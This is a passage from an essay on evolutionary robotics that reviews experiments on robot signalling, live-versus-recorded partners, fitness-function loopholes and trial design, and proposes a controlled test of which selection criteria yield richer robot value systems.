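In the run Quinn analysed, both robots turned on the spot until one faced the other. That robot moved in close and rocked back and forth. If the second robot detected the first at very close range before finishing its own turn, it reversed away and the first robot followed. Rocking close to a partner therefore worked as a signal for the partner to lead.

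Both the signal and the response developed from behavior that was not communication. The earliest successful robots drove in straight lines and soon lost each other. By about generation 100 they could avoid collisions, but pairs that met head-on got stuck, repeatedly moving forward and backing off. Then some robots began to reverse after staying close to another robot for a while. Their partners followed because they already tended to drive forward when nothing blocked them.

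For about 250 generations, the population was split into leaders and followers, and two robots of the same type stayed stuck. Robots that could take either role eventually replaced them. Averaging scores over many partners helped these robots, because in an evenly divided population a specialist would meet the right type in only half its trials, while a robot that could play both roles could succeed in every trial.

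The joint score rewarded robots for staying together before they had any way to signal. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) points out that most theories rely on feedback about whether communication succeeded, although giving such feedback already requires communication. Its model relies instead on differences in behaviour within a large population. In Quinn's experiment, the evolutionary program could provide the feedback because it measured how far each pair had moved.

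In *The origins of communication revisited*, Arranz, Noble and Silverman found similar behaviour with different sensors and a rule-based controller, but doubted that it was communication. They compared it to a driver who keeps circling the block until a waiting passenger sees the car and comes out. The two coordinate, but the driver signals only by doing something like honking three times to call the passenger.

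If robots are signalling, we might expect selection to exaggerate the movement so that partners don't miss it. Arranz and colleagues tried to encourage this by adding sensor noise and giving the robots one or two bits of memory. A few runs produced a larger back-and-forth movement, but there was no general trend, and those runs weren't among the fittest. The researchers conclude that the behaviour is at best a borderline case of signalling. Either way, it depends on a partner, so solo scoring would not have favoured it.

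### Live partners and recordings

A robot that only needs something moving nearby should do as well with a recording of its partner as with the partner itself. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Minimal Agency Detection of Embodied Agents*, evolved simulated agents that could tell live partners from recordings of identical movements. They argue that telling them apart doesn't require a complex internal mechanism for analysing past events, because the difference can emerge from the interaction.

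However, the experimenters had explicitly selected agents that ended interactions when no partner was responding. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction in a Model of Embodied Agents*, removed this criterion from the score. Two clones moved along a line, each with three neurons and a sensor that detected only whether the other was directly opposite. Their score depended on how far from the start they last crossed paths, so they had to find each other, agree on a direction and stay in contact.

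From one starting position, live pairs averaged 268 over 150 trials. Froese and Di Paolo then recorded one agent's movements in the best of these trials and played them back to a live partner 150 times, and the average dropped to 19. The agents coped well with much more sensor and motor noise than they had evolved with, so general fragility does not explain the drop.

In a live pair, each contact made both agents adjust their speed, so they kept separating and meeting again. When a live agent met the recording, which didn't adjust, contacts became more frequent until one of the agent's motor neurons reached its maximum and stopped responding to them. The agent eventually went the other way. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka argue that research on social cognition often neglects such properties of the interaction as a whole.

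The pattern of repeated contact also resembles the enactive idea of an interaction as a source of value in its own right, because the pattern lasts only while both agents respond. The experiment shows that the agent needs a live partner to coordinate, but not that it prefers one, since it never had a choice between a live partner and a recording.

Perceptual crossing experiments offer something like this choice. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, by Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, two agents move around a ring that also contains fixed objects and "shadows". A shadow copies an agent's movements at a distance but can't sense anything. Of 300 evolved controllers, 26 found their partner almost perfectly in extensive tests. The agent that Merritt and colleagues analysed in detail turned back towards whatever it touched, and only a live partner kept turning back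 too.

All these agents had evolved with their own clones. When the researchers paired different successful controllers, the average score was 0.78 for three-neuron agents and 0.84 for four-neuron agents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ability to find a partner carried over perfectly in some pairs and hardly at all in others.

The researchers also gave one agent a decoy that moved back and forth in a fixed rhythm and couldn't respond. The agent stayed with the decoy at many combinations of speed and distance, but not when the decoy moved roughly the way its clone would. So an agent that reliably chooses its live partner over a shadow can still stay with something that doesn't respond to it.

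### When the partner stops being useful

Montes-Gonzalez's e-pucks make it easier to tell what a partner contributes, because they scored only for time on the food, not for staying together. The robots that evolved with a compass to the food stopped signalling, and switching off the signal channel or scrambling its direction made no difference to their score.

The only compass run could easily have ended up silent by chance, since one of the three runs without a compass did too. It is still plausible that the signal was redundant, because robots that can already find the food have little to gain from each other.

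The three runs without a compass had similar scores, but tests on the signal show how differently the robots used it:

| Strategy | Normal | Signal off | Random direction | Loss when moved to larger arena | Score when evolved in larger arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal on the food | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 5% | 0.55 |
| Signal almost constantly off the food ("beacon") | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 23% | 0.23 |
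| No signal | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 36% | 0.39 |

For robots that signalled on the food, a random direction was worse than no signal because it sent them the wrong way. The beacon's drop to 0.10 is harder to interpret because its network received a signal almost all the time. Removing the signal might have disrupted the network even if the information was unimportant. The random-direction test is better evidence that these robots used the signal to steer.

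The larger arena was 1.5 metres across, with trials of 90 seconds. Montes-Gonzalez expected communication to evolve more often there, but again two runs out of three used signals. The benefit of each strategy did change. Robots that signalled while on the food each spent about 15 seconds longer there than robots searching alone, while robots using the beacon did worse than those with no signal. A beacon shows only where the partner is, which doesn't help much if the partner hasn't found the food either.

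Built-in reflexes also affected the scores. Montes-Gonzalez gave some robots innate exploring and obstacle avoidance, and a selection mechanism modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help animals choose between actions. With hand-set priorities, these robots scored 0.26 in one run, and 0.34 in another where they also had a feeding reflex. Three further runs, in which the priorities evolved along with the network, averaged 0.36. Robots controlled by the network alone averaged 0.59.

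The avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle. With the first set of priorities chosen by hand, it was active in 12% of the steps a robot spent on the food with its partner nearby, and never when the partner was far away. But it came just before only 5 of the 46 times a robot left the food. Built-in behaviours seem to have done more harm by interrupting the network's search, as they took control in about a third of all steps.

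When the priorities could evolve, the avoidance reflex weakened in all three runs. An inherited tendency to keep away from nearby objects may suit a robot on its own, but it is a handicap when two robots have to share a small patch of food. Joint scoring can therefore change the value of keeping one's distance, even without adding a preference for company.

### A partner or a means to food

The e-pucks most likely used their partners as a means to food. In the beacon run, a robot on the food must often have received signals from a partner that was elsewhere. If the robots had valued following a partner more than eating, those signals should have drawn them away, but in every run without a compass or reflexes they left the food less than once per trial on average.

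The compass result is weaker evidence about what any individual robot valued. It came from a new population that evolved with different inputs, so it shows what selection maintained when food was easy to find. Tests on a robot that has already evolved would be more direct:

- Remove the partner while the robot is on the food. If the robot leaves to search for it, the partner matters for some reason other than finding that food.
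- Replay the partner's movements and signals from an earlier trial, with the food in the same place. A robot that uses its partner only as a pointer should still find the food. If it fails, it needs a partner that responds, as Froese and Di Paolo's agents did.
- Replace the partner with a robot that has a different controller. If the robot does well with any partner that sends the same signals, it values the information or the behaviour, and not that particular partner.

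The results of these tests can depend on how the robots were scored. Quinn's robots and Froese and Di Paolo's agents had to stay with a partner to score well, so their partners were part of the goal. For the e-pucks, a partner was useful only if it helped them reach the food. Even a robot that failed all three tests might only be following a routine that stops working without its usual partner. An experimenter could test for a preference by letting a robot choose between a live partner and a recording when both lead to the same amount of food.

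## Which experimental choices favour simpler value systems?

An experimenter learns little from testing a robot for a preference if having one would not have improved its ancestors' fitness. Selection keeps the controllers that score well first, and simple reactions are usually easier to find than a value system that balances several needs or learns new ones. If a simple reaction already scores near the maximum, a mutant with a richer value system can score only slightly higher.

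Noise makes small gains matter even less. Suppose a simple controller averages 0.80 and a richer one 0.82, and scores vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.15. With six trials each, the richer controller comes out ahead only about 59% of the time. With 100 trials each, that rises to 83%, but few experimenters can run that many trials for every controller in every generation.

Nelson and colleagues describe the best score levelling off in later generations, which they take as a sign that the fitness function can no longer detect differences between controllers. The controllers may still differ in other ways, including in what they value, but selection no longer acts on those differences.

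A failure to evolve a richer value system may therefore result from how the experiment was set up. Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) argue more generally, in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, that if no run of an evolutionary search finds a certain kind of solution, the experimenter has learned only that such solutions are hard to find, possibly because none exist.

### The landmark task

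One such failure led to a later success. In 1994, Yamauchi and Beer tried to evolve a single network that would control all of a simulated agent's behaviour and let it learn to use a landmark to find a goal. Tuci, Harvey and Quinn report in *Evolving integrated controllers for autonomous learning robots using dynamic neural networks* that this attempt failed. Yamauchi and Beer then divided the controller into modules themselves and evolved each one separately. They also gave the agent a hard-wired reinforcement signal, so it didn't have to evolve a way to recognise success.

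Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003), in *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, evolved a single network with fixed connections that could learn, without hand-designed modules or an external reinforcement signal. It controlled a simulated robot that had to approach or avoid a light, depending on where the reward was. The relation between light and reward changed at unexpected intervals, so the robot had to relearn it.

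Tuci and colleagues attribute their success to the conditions under which the robots evolved. In a talk abstract published by IRIDIA, an artificial intelligence laboratory in Brussels, Tuci says the aim was to find which selection pressures, and what kind of "ecology", make it easier for simple associative learning to evolve. A more demanding fitness score seems to have helped. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots* (2003), Blynel says that Tuci's group needed a very complex fitness function designed specifically for the task. Blynel suspected that the task was hard because the robot had to use the same light sensors for two opposite behaviours.

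Tuci and colleagues' success shows that the earlier failure wasn't due to a basic limit of undivided networks. Because they changed both the task and the score, we can't tell which change mattered more.

### A maze in which memory pays

Blynel's own experiment makes the effect of selection pressure easier to trace, because he kept the fitness function simple and changed the robot's surroundings instead. A simulated Khepera started at the foot of a T-shaped maze with a reward zone in the left or right arm. The zone stayed in the same arm for five trials, and the program reset the network only after the fifth, so the robot could carry information from one trial to the next. Each robot went through this four times, twice with the reward on each side, and scored a point for every trial it ended in the reward zone, up to a maximum of 20.

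The first of the five trials lasted 360 time steps, which was enough to explore the whole maze. The other four lasted 180, too few to explore all of it, and their opposite arm also contained a poison zone that killed the robot.

To show why these details matter, the table compares calculated results for three possible strategies in Blynel's maze and in an easier version where every trial lasts 360 steps and there is no poison.

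| Strategy | Easier version | Blynel's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always turn right and stay there | 10 | 10 |
| Try right first, then left if there is no reward | 20 | 12 |
| Search once, then remember the side | 20 | 20 |

In the easier version, a robot that searches the maze from scratch every time gets the maximum score, so memory gives no advantage. In Blynel's version, the same robot succeeds in all ten trials with the reward on the right, but in only two of the ten with it on the left.

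Robots with the maximum score evolved in 6 of 10 runs, and the best robots in the other four scored around 16. Both scores are well above what a robot could get without memory. The pressure to remember came from the trial lengths and the poison, not from the fitness function, which has no term for memory or learning.

### Loopholes in the score

The most obvious way for an experiment to favour a simple controller is to measure something it can achieve by a shortcut. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey gives the example of a robot meant to cross a crowded floor without bumping into anything. Harvey says that if the experimenter scores robots by how far they travel in a fixed time, they typically get high scores by driving rapidly round a tight circle.

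A robot that drives at 10 cm per second round a circle with a 10 cm radius covers six metres in a minute but never gets more than 20 cm from where it started. Once it has found a clear patch of floor, it doesn't need to detect obstacles. Harvey's remedy is to reward fairly straight movement, as Floreano and Mondada's maze score did. Scoring the distance between the robot's first and last positions would also remove the advantage of circling, but it would penalise a robot that explored widely and then came back.

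Blynel encountered a different loophole in an experiment before the T-maze. The robot could move only back and forth along a line, with a light at one end and a black stripe at the other. The reward zone stayed at one end for three trials and then moved to the other end for three more. When Blynel scored robots by their total time in the zone, they evolved to collect points at one end only. A robot that always went left could be in the zone for up to half the time, and that score was apparently high enough to prevent better strategies from evolving.

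Blynel closed the loophole by subtracting a penalty:

fitness ∝ f₁ + f₂ − |f₁ − f₂|

Here f₁ is the time spent in the zone when it was on the left, and f₂ is the time spent there when it was on the right. The formula equals twice the smaller value, so a robot that never succeeds at one end scores 0 however well it does at the other. After this change, good robots evolved in about 40 generations on average. A typical one went left by default, turned back if it found no reward there, and went straight to the right in the following trials.

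The weight of the penalty, λ, matters too. A robot that is perfect at one end and useless at the other has f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = 0, as shares of the total time, so it scores 0.5(1 − λ). A clumsy robot that spends a fifth of the total time in the zone at each end scores 0.4 whatever λ is. The one-sided robot wins by 0.45 to 0.4 when λ = 0.1 but loses by 0.35 to 0.4 when λ = 0.3, and the ranking changes at λ = 0.2. An experimenter who had picked 0.1 might have concluded that robots of this kind couldn't learn to use both ends.

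Zhao and colleagues (2026) first screened rewards for their crowd-crossing robot with a rule that left a milder loophole, because it did not measure how often the robot got in people's way. A robot trained on rewards screened this way has little reason to treat people as more than obstacles to avoid hitting.

### How trials are combined

A plain average can hide a complete failure in one trial. Written out, Rohde and Di Paolo's rule for giving more weight to bad trials is

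F = Σⱼ Fⱼ · 2^−(j−1) / Σⱼ 2^−(j−1)

where Fⱼ is the score on the j-th worst trial. With six trials, the weights before division are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which add up to about 1.97. The worst trial therefore carries 51% of the total and the others carry 25%, 13%, 6%, 3% and 2%.

Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on five trials and 0 on the sixth, while another scores 0.6 on all six. The first agent has the higher plain average, 0.75 against 0.6. Under Rohde and Di Paolo's rule, its five good trials have a combined weight of only 0.49, so it scores about 0.44 and ranks below the second agent, which still scores 0.6. The first agent would need about 0.31 on its worst trial to match the second.

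Weighting an agent's worst trials most heavily can favour richer value systems when the trials take place in different worlds. If a fixed preference for light works in five worlds and fails in the sixth, the agent can still score well on a plain average, but the weighted rule counts the sixth world most.

However, the same rule can penalise learning. An agent may score 0 on one trial because it has a fixed preference that fails there, or because it is using that trial to find out what to do in the other five. The rule gives both agents 0.44, and ranks both below an agent that does moderately well everywhere and learns nothing. One solution is to average the trials within a lifetime first, and then apply the weights across worlds. Blynel avoided the problem by making the first trial long and free of poison, so a robot could explore and still score its point.

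### Which sensors the robot has

A sensor can make a richer value system unnecessary by directly providing the information a robot needs. Montes-Gonzalez's e-pucks, for example, stopped signalling once they had a compass to the food. But leaving out a sensor can make a richer system almost impossible. The homing Khepera returned on time because its network received the battery level. Without that input, it would have had to keep track of time or distance.

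Robots can also use cues that the experimenter didn't intend to give them. In *Evolution of Embodied Agents on a Numerical Cognition Task*, Izquierdo wanted simulated agents to find food by counting landmarks along a line, a task inspired by honeybee studies. He varied the landmarks' positions because an agent could otherwise have travelled a fixed distance and stopped without counting.

Jakobi and colleagues turn this into a general rule for simulations. The experimenter first identifies the few interactions between robot and world that the behaviour depends on. Everything else in the simulation should vary randomly from trial to trial, enough that a controller does best by ignoring it. The necessary interactions should also vary, but only slightly, so that the controller can tolerate differences between simulation and reality. They recommend this mainly so that controllers will work on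 real robots, but it also removes many of the shortcuts that could make a richer controller unnecessary.

### How rich the world is and how long a life lasts

A robot in a world with one resource has little reason to value anything else. Adding a second resource favours a more complex value system only if a fixed routine can't supply both. Suppose a robot needs food and water, a full store of each lasts 60 seconds, and the two sources are ten seconds apart. The robot can refill each store every 20 seconds by travelling back and forth, without ever detecting whether it is hungry or thirsty, although an observer might well describe it as balancing two needs. It would have to respond to its needs only if the supplies were irregular, for example if one source sometimes ran dry.

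Harvey describes a natural example of this kind of change. The flower *Malvastrum rotundifolium* turns overnight to face the expected sunrise. The direction of sunrise shifts with the seasons, and experiments show that some plants need only a couple of days to learn a new one. If the sun always rose in the same place, an inherited direction would work just as well.

But making the world more demanding can stop evolution, as Barandiaran found when he tuned his foragers' food and poison. Togelius (2003), in *Evolution of the layers in a subsumption architecture robot controller*, reviewed earlier attempts to evolve learning and concluded that "learning is hard". Even when a robot only had to learn whether to go left or right, and had a strong signal to learn from, researchers usually had to adjust many parameters and redesign the fitness function. All the learning experiments Togelius had seen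 took place in extremely simple environments.

The length of a robot's life matters because learning takes time at the start and helps only later. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right, it stays there for the robot's whole life, and the robot can try only one side per trial. A robot with an inherited preference for one side succeeds in half its trials on average. A robot that can learn must guess on the first trial but succeeds on all the others, so it averages 50% if its life lasts one trial, 75% if it lasts two and 90% if it lasts five.

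Many experimenters reset the network before every trial to make the trials independent. This has the same effect as limiting the robot's life to one trial, because the robot loses whatever it has learned and so cannot benefit from learning across trials.

Making each trial longer can remove the need to learn. In the easier version of Blynel's maze, a robot with plenty of time could search both arms on every trial. Learning helps most when a robot has many trials in its life and little time in each.

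### What the controller is made of

The network and its genetic encoding can also favour simple solutions before selection acts. In Rohde and Di Paolo's experiment, a light-seeker could have up to five hidden neurons, but each one existed only if its gene, a number between 0 and 1, was above 0.7. If the starting genes were spread evenly over that range, each hidden neuron had a 30% chance of existing, and about one in six starting networks had none.

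The robot they analysed had none either, and its neurons all responded quickly, so it could hardly have remembered anything. We would expect this from selection alone, because seeking light didn't require memory. But the encoding also favoured this result, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Evolving a second behaviour can also be hard in a network that already does one thing well. Togelius cites Nolfi's finding that cutting selected connections in an evolved network could make it easier to evolve further. Togelius suggests that after a period of evolution almost every connection has a substantial strength, whether or not the behaviour depends on it. A change that supports a new behaviour is then likely to damage the old one. If that is right, a robot evolved to seek light will tend to lose some of that ability as it starts to respond to a second need, and selection may remove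 the robot before the second response is useful.

Togelius evolved one part of the controller, froze it, and added another part on top with a new fitness function. He compared this layered method with three others on the same task, in which a simulated robot had to learn which of several lights to approach while avoiding obstacles. One used a single network and fitness function, another changed the fitness function during the run, and the third used several parts but only one fitness function. He concluded that the layered method was better for many tasks. It may well make a richer system easier to evolve, but the experimenter has to decide what the parts are, as Yamauchi and Beer did with their modules.

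### Which runs get published

Researchers usually analyse only one or two evolved robots in detail, and their choice affects readers' impressions of the results. Rohde and Di Paolo's simple robot used a typical strategy, but choosing a robot for simplicity alone would be misleading. If each run had a 90% chance of producing a robot with a richer value system, an experimenter who did ten runs and analysed the simplest robot would still get one with a simple value system about 65% of the time.

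Researchers who want to demonstrate learning have the opposite incentive. They may redesign an experiment until learning appears and report only the final version, so readers don't know how many set-ups failed. The literature may therefore make robots look simpler than they typically are in some studies and better at learning in others, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Blynel's report of all ten T-maze runs is more useful than a report of one impressive robot would have been, because it shows how often the method worked.

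### The case for simple experiments

Defenders of simple experiments can reply that no experiment is free of bias, because evolution often needs rewards for partial success to get started. As Togelius puts it, "Evolution must be encouraging." Richer value systems are unlikely to appear all at once, so they would need such rewards too.

This is a good reason to accept some bias, but the experimenter can still check which robots it favours. The penalty that made Blynel's robots use both ends of the line also introduced a bias, in favour of the more flexible robots.

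Another defence is that researchers can fully analyse a simple agent. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* does this for a simulated agent that evolved to catch circular objects and avoid diamond-shaped ones, examining its behaviour and the mechanisms behind it in depth. The agent gives researchers a complete case on which to try out their methods of explanation, and isn't meant as a serious model of how animals tell shapes apart.

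Blynel analysed a robot that searched for a reward in a T-maze. He compared the network's activity after the robot found the reward on the left and on the right, and noticed that one of the four hidden neurons ended in very different states. He then started the robot 51 times with different values for that neuron and every other neuron at zero. The robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1. The robot's apparent knowledge of the reward's location therefore depended, at least at the junction, on that one neuron's value. This would be much harder to establish in a network of thousands of neurons.

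Harvey argues that simple agents can also serve as existence proofs. If a robot with a known, simple mechanism shows some ability, then that ability doesn't require any further ingredient. A robot that seeks light without a value module proves that seeking light doesn't need one, but it doesn't prove that richer value systems wouldn't evolve under other conditions. Harvey also says that evolved controllers are more often than not complex and opaque, so evolution doesn't guarantee a controller that anyone can understand.

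### A fair test

The experiments most often cited for and against bodily and interactive criteria can't show which kind produces richer value systems, because Barandiaran's foragers, the homing Khepera and the e-pucks had different bodies, worlds, networks and algorithms as well as different fitness functions. A fair test would vary only the criterion.

One version could put pairs of simulated robots in an arena with a charger and select one group for mean battery charge, one for mean proximity to the charger and one for joint time at the charger. A fourth group would get random scores, to show what evolves without selection. Both robots should be present in every condition, even when the score ignores one of them. Otherwise the robots with a joint score would also have a richer environment, which could explain any difference between the groups. For the same reason, the partners should be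 clones in every condition or in none.

Before starting, the experimenter should check that a richer value system would score higher than a simple one. One way is to hand-build a controller that switches between needs and learns where the charger is, then compare it with the best simple controller on each score. If the two do equally well, the world is too easy, and a failure to evolve anything richer would be uninformative. Using a second, harder world would also help, because the effect of a criterion can depend on the world.

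After evolution, the experimenter would score the best robot from every run on every criterion, in fresh trials. This would show, for example, whether robots selected for battery charge also end up close to the charger, and whether robots selected for joint time keep their own batteries full. High scores on several criteria wouldn't by themselves demonstrate a richer value system, since driving to the charger and staying there could satisfy all three. The robots would therefore need further tests:

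- Change the battery level while keeping the robot's position the same, as Floreano and Mondada did. A robot that regulates its energy should behave differently when it is full and when it is nearly empty.
- Swap the left and right sensors for long enough to allow recovery. A robot that recovers has some way of restoring its preference, whereas one that just keeps driving away from the charger does not.
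- Add a new kind of charger with an unfamiliar marking, along with a decoy that has a different unfamiliar marking and supplies nothing. A robot that has come to value the new charger should return to it more often than to the decoy. A robot that is merely attracted to new things should visit both.

The results of the sensor test may depend on the type of network. In earlier work that Blynel summarises, networks whose connections changed during a trial coped better when the environment changed after evolution, but networks with fixed connections were easier to evolve for tasks that required learning. The experimenter should therefore use both kinds, or at least avoid drawing general conclusions from only one.

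Too few runs can also keep richer value systems from appearing in the results. If a criterion produces a richer value system in 10% of runs on average, there is a 35% chance that none will appear in ten runs, and a 4% chance that none will appear in 30. Comparing two criteria takes more runs. If one produced richer value systems in 1 of 10 runs and the other in 4 of 10, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. With 3 of 30 and 12 of 30, it would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

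The whole test would need 240 runs, 30 for each combination of the four scoring conditions and two worlds. If each run took six hours, as it did on Montes-Gonzalez's computer, a single desktop machine would need 60 days. Using both kinds of network would double that.
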